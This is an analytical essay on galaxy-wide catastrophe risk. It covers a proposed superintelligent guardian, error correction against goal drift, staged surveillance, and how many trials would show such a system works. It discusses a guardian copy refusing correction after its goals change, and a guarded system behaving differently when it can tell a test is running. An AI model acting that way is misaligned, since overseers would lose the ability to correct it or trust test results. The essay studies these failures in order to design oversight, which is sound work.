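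Stone's list also includes time travel, changes to the constants of physics and collisions with other universes, most of which he gives a 10 per cent chance of being real. He adds hostile superintelligence and hostile aliens. He calls all these figures his best guesses. If the dangers are independent, multiplying his chance that each is real by his chance that it would end a galactic civilisation gives a 99.6 per cent chance that at least one could do so. Leaving out self-replicating machines, superintelligence and aliens lowers the figure to 74 per cent, and leaving out vacuum decay as well lowers it to 48 per cent. Most of the total therefore depends on whether attackers can beat defenders and whether vacuum decay is possible, which physics has not settled. Stone has since become less sure, and his estimate now varies from day to day between 20 and 70 per cent.

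The speed of the danger determines how much warning other settlements would get. If something travels at speed v from a distance d, and a warning sets out at the same moment at the speed of light c, the warning arrives earlier by

d/v − d/c

If dangerous machines travelled at a tenth of light speed, a settlement would have nine years' warning for every light-year of distance. A settlement 100 light-years away would have 900 years to prepare. If the machines travelled at 99 per cent of light speed, it would have about a year. A bubble of vacuum decay would arrive with almost no warning, so the guardian would have to stop the experiment before it started.

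### Small chances in many places

Stone's main argument is that a danger that spreads across the galaxy has to start only once, and every independent star system is another place where it might. He concludes that, given enough systems and time, the chance that somebody starts it is effectively 100 per cent. He thinks the most likely motive would be to end suffering on an astronomical scale.

Suppose a billion inhabited systems each have a one in a trillion chance per century of starting such a catastrophe. In Sotos's model, with star systems in place of people, the chance that at least one does so in a given century is about one in 1,000. The median lifetime of the civilisation would be about 69,000 years, less than a signal would take to cross the galaxy. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving a million years, each system's risk would have to be 1,000 times lower, or one in a million billion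 per century.

Ćirković mentions a common standard called the asteroid test, which treats a human-made risk as acceptable if it is smaller than the largest natural risk that people can't yet avoid. Researchers have traditionally put the risk of extinction from an asteroid at about one in 100 million per year, or one in a million per century. Each of the billion systems would pass the test because its risk is a million times smaller, but their combined risk would be a thousand times the limit. A government that judged only its own experiments could therefore act responsibly and still contribute to an unacceptable total.

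However, the step from "many chances" to "almost certain" assumes that the risk stays roughly constant. If the total risk started at one in 1,000 per century but fell by 1 per cent every century, it would add up to only about 10 per cent over all future time. A civilisation could escape Stone's conclusion if it kept getting safer faster than it added new systems and the improvements reached all of them. If a danger turns out to be physically impossible, its risk is zero however many systems there are.

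### Stone's six requirements

Stone thinks a civilisation that wants to settle the galaxy safely would need a governing system that could:

- spread ahead of the settlers, or at least with them;
- resist every attempt to overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it;
- know every route to a galaxy-wide catastrophe or to astronomical suffering;
- observe any activity that forms part of such a route;
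- stop anyone from completing one;
- notice emerging alien civilisations and either work with them or become part of them.

The middle requirements amount to complete knowledge and complete power, and Stone writes that they "basically describe God". He concludes that the system would probably have to be a superintelligence. These requirements are stricter than anything in the reference case, which allows one miss in 8.2 million attempts. A real system could only approach them, and the calculation above roughly estimates how close it would have to come.

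Stone wants the system in place before the first mission that could lead to further settlements, because each settlement might send out others that nobody on Earth controls. One reply to his post argues that a superintelligence would almost certainly exist long before then and would already control the places people settled. Stone is less sure. He cites a forecast with a median date of 2248 for the first crewed mission to another star and a one in four chance of one by 2116, but he thinks advanced AI could make such a mission possible before anyone builds a superintelligence.

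An early launch might still be correctable. A ship travelling at 1 per cent of light speed would take 424 years to reach Proxima. A guardian in a ship ten times as fast could leave up to 380 years later and still get there first. Stone would rather not depend on this, because the settlers might reject the guardian when they met it.

### A copy of the guardian in every settlement

The simplest way around the delay is to send a copy of the guardian with each group of settlers. It could build its own sensors and robots on arrival and respond to local attempts to build catastrophic technology as quickly as the original does on Earth. But if its goals changed, nobody could correct it quickly. News of a change at Proxima would take 4.2 years to reach Earth, a correction would take at least as long to arrive, and the copy might by then refuse it.

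Keeping a record of the goals is the easier part, because a computer can compare several copies of a file and repair any that differ. Suppose the guardian takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and each stored bit has a one in a million chance of flipping each year. If the guardian kept nine copies in separate places and reset every bit to the majority value once a year, the chance of even one permanent error in a billion years would be about one in a million. This assumes that errors in different copies are independent. A single disaster or attack could damage all nine, so the guardian would have to spread them widely and protect them.

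A guardian's behaviour can still change even if its file stays intact, because it has to keep learning as it meets weapons and customs its makers never imagined. If its goals are stored separately from everything else it knows, it can learn without altering them. But human values seem to be mixed in with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so new experiences can shift them. An AI might have the same problem.

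The guardian could limit the drift in several ways. It could store its original version and occasionally wake that version to ask whether it approves of what its successor is doing. It could require several versions with different experiences to agree before any major decision. It could test each new version on thousands of simulated emergencies before giving it any power. It could also avoid material that tends to make its versions behave unpredictably, although avoiding unfamiliar ideas may make it slow to recognise a new kind of weapon.

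The copy would also have to remain stronger than the people it polices. If it controlled most of the settlement's industry, it would have the resources to watch anyone capable of threatening it. If it had to compete with equally powerful rivals, it might have to change its goals to survive. Meeting a more advanced alien civilisation could also end its dominance, no matter how stable its goals were.

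A superintelligence that started with the right goals could therefore plausibly keep them for millions of years. Even if this is technically feasible, people might never agree to build such a system. They would have good reason to hesitate, because error correction preserves a mistake in the goals as reliably as it preserves the rest.

The number of copies makes the standard much harder to meet. If there were a billion copies, and any one whose goals changed could destroy the rest, a 99 per cent chance that none changed in a million years would require each copy's chance of changing to be less than one in a million billion per century. Identical copies also share flaws, so a rare situation that corrupts one will corrupt every other copy that encounters it, and a billion settlements will encounter many rare situations.

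### Other ways to reduce the risk

Stone later pointed out that his conclusion depends on settlements being powerful enough to start a catastrophe, independent enough to make their own decisions, and numerous. Removing any of these conditions would greatly reduce the risk.

#### Monitors on every ship

A full guardian might be unnecessary if each ship carried a simpler monitor that looked only for the few projects capable of spreading between stars. The monitor could delete all other data and alert other settlements if it found one. This would be much less intrusive than a freedom tag. The equipment for an experiment as large as a star would also be hard to hide.

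Launches would be a good point of control at first. Accelerating a 1,000-tonne ship to a tenth of light speed takes at least 4.5 × 10^20 joules, about nine months of the world's present energy use. Nobody could do that secretly, so the guardian could refuse to let any ship leave without a monitor. But the energy falls in proportion to the mass. A one-kilogram probe would need 125 million kilowatt-hours, or about $10 million worth of electricity at 8 cents each, if no energy were wasted. If a probe that small could build a settlement when it arrived, many companies could afford to launch one once the launcher existed.

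The monitors could also get help only from one another. If the monitor at Proxima raised an alarm but had no robots of its own, help would still take decades to arrive.

#### Limits on resources

If triggering vacuum decay took the energy of a hundred stars, a law that limited each civilisation to one star would stop any of them from doing it alone. An enforcer with far more than a hundred stars could contain anyone who broke the limit. Without an enforcer, neighbouring civilisations could agree to act together against a violator, but this works only if enough of them keep the agreement and can reach the violator in time.

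This limit on energy resembles the draft treaty that limits unmonitored AI chips to groups of 16, and it has a similar weakness, since a hundred civilisations could pool energy from their stars just as smugglers could connect their chips. Nobody knows what the limit should be. It also would not stop self-replicating machines, which can start with very little and grow, or dangerous ideas, which take almost no energy to send.

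#### Identical founding systems

Every settlement could start with the same AI, laws and instructions. If they all behaved identically, a billion separate chances of catastrophe would become close to a single chance. In the example above, the risk would fall from one in 1,000 per century to about one in a trillion.

The settlements would face different conditions, so they would gradually diverge. A central authority could send updates to keep them alike, but they would take tens of thousands of years to reach the other side of the galaxy. One bad update could also harm every settlement it reached, like the CrowdStrike failure on a much larger scale. Uniformity would also take away much of the settlers' freedom, which is Ćirković's main objection.

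#### Staying in one solar system

If nobody left the solar system, every settlement would be within a few hours of Earth by radio, and the number of places to watch would stay manageable. People could still send machines to other stars to collect energy and materials, as long as the machines couldn't be repurposed. If digital minds are possible, large populations might also live in simulated worlds with no access to physical equipment.

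This option gives up most of what humanity could gain from the universe and leaves us exposed to anything that could destroy a whole solar system. Torres favours delay but accepts that people will eventually have to leave Earth, because the Sun will make it uninhabitable in about a billion years. Ćirković adds that if aliens exist, they could settle the galaxy instead, and a humanity confined to one star would be an easy target for any that were hostile.

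### Reasons the danger may be smaller

#### Defence may be easier than attack

Defenders on a space station can also dodge, which a planet can't do. A gunner at Proxima who aims a laser at a station near Earth sees where it was 4.2 years ago, and the beam takes another 4.2 years to arrive. If the station accelerated unpredictably at only a ten-millionth of Earth's gravity, it could by then be 36 million kilometres from where the gunner expected.

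Stone first believed that attackers would win in the end, though he called this a minority view. He imagined self-replicating machines that studied each defence and redesigned themselves to defeat it. He now thinks basic physics probably favours defenders. Another commenter on Stone's post argues that a civilisation with a Dyson swarm, a vast collection of satellites capturing most of a star's energy, would be almost impossible to destroy unless physicists are badly wrong about how the universe works.

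Strong defences would protect each settlement from its neighbours, but they would also protect a settlement that was preparing a catastrophe from anyone who came to stop it. A guardian would therefore have to be inside each settlement before its defences went up. No known defence would protect a settlement from vacuum decay.

#### Settlements that keep moving apart

In a discussion of Stone's post, one commenter suggested that settlers who left in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would separate at nearly twice that speed, so no single disaster could catch them all. Another pointed out that speeds don't add up this way. Two ships that each leave Earth at 70 per cent of light speed move apart, as measured from either ship, at

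(0.7 + 0.7) / (1 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.94

times the speed of light. A disaster that spreads at light speed will therefore catch them eventually. If it starts T years after a ship leaves the same place at speed v, it catches the ship T/(1 − v/c) years after departure. A ship with a head start of 1,000 years at 99 per cent of light speed would have about 100,000 years in total. It would lose this advantage if it stopped to settle anywhere, so the survivors would be a thin shell of travellers who could never safely slow down.

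The expansion of the universe could separate groups permanently. The second commenter, relying on an answer from an AI model, estimated that this would take about 20 billion years for two such ships. Another estimate in the discussion is that the galaxies nearest to ours will be cut off from the rest of the universe in 100 to 150 billion years. Either separation would come far too late to help a civilisation with a median lifetime of 69,000 years.

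#### Advanced societies may come to agree

Perhaps any society wise enough to cross the galaxy would also avoid destroying it. The settlements would only have to agree to leave certain experiments alone. They might do so because they share moral insight, because they have similar AI systems, or because nearly everyone wants to survive. Stone now regards this possibility as one of the best reasons to be less alarmed.

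But societies can agree even when some of their members don't. On Earth, an overwhelming majority already opposes destroying civilisation, yet the reference case still includes 8,200 people who would do it. Moral reflection might even increase that number if Stone is right that the most likely motive is to end suffering.

A commenter on Stone's post proposes that distant civilisations could also cooperate through acausal trade. Each would predict what the others wanted and act on it, expecting them to do the same, so they would not need to exchange messages. Superintelligences that could simulate one another accurately might manage this. It would work only with partners who wanted something in return, and Stone doubts that anyone could be confident enough that it would work to stake the whole future on it.

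## Building the system in order and testing that it works

The requirements so far describe a guardian that is already fully equipped and staffed. Bostrom expects building one to take years, but there might be only hours or days of warning. In his example, a laboratory publishes a paper in *Science*, and a week later a blogger explains how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. The warning time could even be negative if people refuse to believe in the danger or if governments can't explain it without spreading the idea.

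### Before or after the first disaster

Waiting for a first disaster has some advantages. Planners would know which technology they were guarding against, so they could watch for a few materials or actions instead of everything. The public would be much more willing to accept the system. If no such technology ever appeared, the world would have saved the money and avoided giving anyone a tool for oppression.

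But the survivors would need enough time to build it. If each of the reference case's 820 attempts a year destroyed a city and killed a million people, the deaths would within 18 months reach 15 per cent of the world's population, which is Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation. If a single attempt killed everyone, no one would be left to learn from it.

Bostrom also suggests that building early might make oppression less likely, because a careful project started in calm times could pre-empt a worse one started in a panic. This is plausible, since a frightened government would probably leave out safeguards to save time. However, a finished system would remain a temptation to abuse. Bostrom quotes a writer who imagines cameras in every home that the authorities can switch on only with a warrant. The authorities might respect that rule for years, until someone who would ignore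 it took power.

His partial remedy is to require several independent parties to agree before the system runs, and to show each official only the information they need. Getting that agreement takes time. If five governments each needed a day to agree, one after another, the system would start too late for a danger that gave only hours of warning.

Standby would also save only a little over half the cost of the freedom tag. The cheapest version was estimated earlier at $103 per person per year, and about $47 of that is for devices, charging and maintenance, which standby would still require. Keeping everyone's tag ready but silent would therefore cost about $385 billion a year. Tags that nobody checks would also fail unnoticed. If they last three years on average and fail at random, 28 per cent would have stopped working after a year in standby, and 2.3 billion people would be unwatched when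 the system was switched on. The tags would at least have to test themselves regularly and report the result.

A reasonable compromise is to keep only the personal sensors on standby. The controls on scarce materials and the inspections of known sites would run all the time, because they affect relatively few people.

### What to build first

Bostrom would start with partial measures. For biology, he suggests better tracking of key materials and equipment, stricter checks on biotechnology suppliers' customers, and background checks on staff in some laboratories. A superintelligence could build the whole system in stages too, with each stage reducing the work left for the next.

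Chokepoints come first because they involve the fewest sites and get harder to control with every untracked chip or DNA synthesiser sold. Known facilities come next, since inspectors already have most of the addresses.

Response forces should come before wider coverage, because an alarm is useless if nobody can respond to it. They could also practise on the few alarms from known facilities before billions of new sensors produced many more. Wider coverage comes last because it is the most expensive and intrusive step and takes the longest.

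| Stage | Still exposed afterwards | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoints | Items sold earlier, and weapons made from common materials | Agreement among the supplier countries |
| Known facilities | Undeclared sites and private homes | Access, and training about 70,000 inspectors |
| Response forces | Projects that nobody has noticed | Building about 23,000 bases and staffing them with 460,000 people |
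| Wider coverage | Broken sensors, states that refuse, and projects that look harmless | Making and installing billions of devices |

The early stages are worth having even if they fall far short of the final standard. In the earlier example, 82,000 people can at first destroy civilisation, and the number doubles every two years. With no policing, the chance of a catastrophe in the first ten years is 52 per cent. If chokepoint controls started in year 2 and stopped 90 per cent of attempts, the chance would fall to 9 per cent. Waiting ten years to switch on a perfect system would leave the chance over those years at 52 per cent.

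### What a superintelligence could speed up

A superintelligence could do the design work, write the software and search the world's customs records in days or weeks. If phone makers cooperated, it could send monitoring software to several billion existing phones almost at once. Monitoring of communications could therefore be in place much earlier than the rest of the last stage, although many people would object to it just as strongly.

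New hardware is slower. Manufacturers sell about 1.2 billion smartphones a year. If factories made freedom tags at that rate and each tag lasted three years, at most 3.6 billion would be working at once, enough for fewer than half of all people. Keeping everyone supplied with one working tag would take 2.7 billion replacements a year, and keeping everyone supplied with three would take 8.2 billion.

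The labor needed to install cameras depends on the number of rooms. If a technician can install eight cameras a day, one per room, and works 250 days a year, about 310 technicians could equip the 620,000 rooms in ordinary biology laboratories within a year. Equipping the 8 billion rooms in the world's homes would take a million technicians four years.

Robots that build more robots could speed up construction. A thousandfold increase in capacity takes about ten doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year or ten months at one a month. Nobody knows which rate a superintelligence could achieve. Either way, its first robots would have to come from existing factories.

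### States that stay outside

Persuading governments may take longer than building anything. Bostrom warns that a few reluctant countries can delay an agreement for decades, and that by the time one of them is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. The nuclear test-ban treaty has had both problems. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

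If one malicious act could kill billions, Bostrom would make no exception even for a well-governed state that refused surveillance because its constitution protects privacy. He compares such a state to a failed state where pirates and terrorists can shelter.

The arithmetic supports him in the case of the most destructive weapons. In the reference case, a country with 1 per cent of the world's population would produce 8.2 attempts a year. If nobody policed it, there would be an even chance of a catastrophe within 31 days. An unpoliced country of one million people would produce one attempt every ten years, with an even chance of a catastrophe within seven years. As with broken tags, the worldwide limit would be about 1,000 unpoliced people, even if the system worked perfectly everywhere else.

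Forcing the country to join might start a war, but the guardian could reduce the danger without doing so. A country outside the system may still depend on suppliers inside it, so chokepoint controls could work there even though cameras couldn't. Inspecting everything that left the country would protect the rest of the world somewhat against bombs, but much less against a disease. The guardian could also give the government sensors to operate, which would help a great deal but wouldn't be enough. If the country had 1 per cent of the world's population and stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts on its own, it would still have a 56 per cent chance of missing at least one in a century.

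### How many trials would prove that it works

Once the system is running, someone has to decide whether it is good enough. A few years without a catastrophe would show very little. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for such cases. If a complication has not happened in n patients, where n is more than 30, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval.

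The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures by luck. If a system misses a share p of attempts, the chance of n trials without a miss is

(1 − p)^n

If the guardian misses each attempt with probability p, the chance that it gets through n trials without a miss falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets the tolerable miss rate of 1.2 in 10 million, its testers would therefore need about 25 million trials without a miss. Waiting for that many real attempts would take 30,000 years. If the guardian missed once, the testers would need about 39 million trials in total.

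A system that only just met the target would almost certainly fail this test, because it would miss an average of three times in 25 million trials. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a system would have to miss only one attempt in 490 million, which is nearly 60 times better than the target.

Upper limits can mislead planners in the other direction. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using them in later decisions as a precaution can backfire. For example, a sensor with 300 clean trials has an upper limit of 1 per cent on its miss rate, and one with 3,000 has a limit of 0.1 per cent. A planner who treated these limits as the actual miss rates might replace the first sensor, although neither has ever failed. The paper recommends combining the trial results with everything else people know about the risk, but for a new kind of weapon that may be very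 little.

Testing each layer separately takes far fewer trials, but it can't show whether the layers fail together. Four independent layers that each miss 1 per cent of attempts would meet the target, and 300 clean trials are enough to show that a layer is that good, so testing all four would take 1,200 trials instead of 25 million. But finding a shared failure that affects one attempt in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials of the whole system.

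Engineers who build critical software have the same difficulty. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini revisit their argument from 20 years earlier that developers often can't prove extreme reliability before a system goes into use. They had considered testing, records of how reliability improves, backup components and good engineering practice, and each kind of evidence ran into limits as the requirements became stricter.

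### Covert tests of real security systems

It takes far fewer trials to show that a system is bad. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 trials. Officials confirmed the result to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*. With only 70 trials, the true detection rate for such attempts could have been as high as about 12 per cent, which is still very poor.

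The government has never published the full results of its covert tests of airport screening. Bumgardner (2019), in *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations*, told Congress that the inspector general's office had found weaknesses in all four rounds since 2014, but that the details were classified. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, cite a source who said screening failed more than half the time in that year's round.

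The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the screening, also tests it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, analysed 12,000 of these tests from the 2017 financial year and about 3,600 from the first half of the next. At passenger checkpoints, testers from headquarters consistently recorded lower detection rates than testers who worked at the airport, and the gap was larger than TSA's quality standard allowed. One likely reason, according to the auditors, was that screeners could tell when local staff were testing them. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, and at another, a screener said that staff often recognised the test bag.

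GAO also tests the controls on radioactive material that somebody could use in a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactivity with ordinary explosives. In 2016 it tried three times to get a licence for a fake company and succeeded once, according to White (2016), a health physicist at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In a later investigation that began in 2020, GAO succeeded in placing two of three orders, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. GAO's staff refused the deliveries, so the material went back to the sellers. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) estimates that the amount in one such order could cause billions of dollars of social and economic harm. These tests are too few to establish how often the controls fail, but they show that the controls could be beaten.

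Agencies did not always fix the weaknesses they knew about. By September 2018, TSA had not formally resolved any of the nine vulnerabilities that its own inspectors had submitted since 2015, and in some cases it had taken up to seven months to choose an office to start work. The NRC's staff proposed a rule to tighten checks on buyers of radioactive material, but the commissioners were "unable to reach a decision". The agency dropped the rule in April 2024, according to the Federal Register (2024). In June 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reported that the NRC had carried out none of the nine recommendations that GAO had listed as priorities a year earlier. A superintelligence could correct its own software much faster than these agencies acted, but it would still need governments to change their laws.

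### Who should design the trials

The guardian could easily simulate 25 million attempts, but it would leave out any kind of attack it had not thought of. Suppose 1 per cent of real attempts are of a kind that its simulations omit, and it misses half of those. About four attempts a year would get through, even if it had stopped every simulated one. Even an honest guardian trying to find its own faults would have this problem.

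Planted exercises, in which people carry out harmless imitations of an attempt, also test the sensors and the responders. Running 25 million over ten years would mean about 6,850 a day, not far below the 8,200 innocent people inspectors visit daily in the earlier example. Exercises would outnumber real attempts by about 3,000 to one, so responders might assume that real attempts were exercises too. Any important change to the system would also restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

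The guardian must not know which attempts are exercises. This is hard to arrange if it watches everyone, because it would see the testers preparing. The testers would need to prepare unwatched, but the reference case allows only about 1,000 unwatched people at a time, which is too few for even one tester for each of the 6,850 daily exercises. A separately built system could watch the testers instead and keep their plans from the guardian.

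Independent inspectors should therefore choose the trials, and ideally they should gain something from finding a failure. Some of the best inspectors might come from a state that distrusts the guardian. But inspectors can only test ideas they have thought of, and a superintelligence may think of more, so it makes sense to use trials from both. Their results should be reported separately so that a million easy simulations are not pooled with a thousand difficult exercises.

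### Signs of silent failure

Between trials, a sensor that has stopped working can look the same as one with nothing to detect. Bumgardner says that in 2014 TSA had no independent way to tell whether the explosives scanners in its airports were meeting their detection standard. It had spent $540 million on checked-bag screening equipment since 2009, but the results of the covert tests had not improved.

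If a system normally raises some false alarms, a long silence suggests that its equipment may have failed. At one false alarm per million person-days, a town of 100,000 people should produce about nine in 90 days. The chance of none is about one in 8,000, so the guardian should respond to 90 days of silence by sending somebody to check the equipment. In a village of 1,000 people, the chance of 90 days without a false alarm is 91 per cent, so silence is almost no evidence of a fault. The guardian would have to send regular test signals to the sensors there.

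A change in the alarm rate is another warning sign. The guardian expects about 8,200 false alarms a day worldwide, and chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 200. A fall to 7,800 would mean that something had changed. People's habits might be different, or a software update might have made the detectors less sensitive. But real attempts average just over two a day, so if the detectors began to miss half of them, the total would fall by only about one. Nobody would notice that, so only planted exercises could reveal the failure.

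The most dangerous sign is several layers failing together. After the 2015 airport tests, the DHS inspector general's office reported failures of technology, procedures and people, and "layers of security simply missing". The guardian could look for such patterns in the attempts it stops. If four independent layers each catch 99 per cent, about 82 of the 8,200 attempts in a decade should get past the first layer and about one past the second. If ten got past the second, the layers would almost certainly share a weakness, and the guardian would have a chance to find it before an attempt got past all four.
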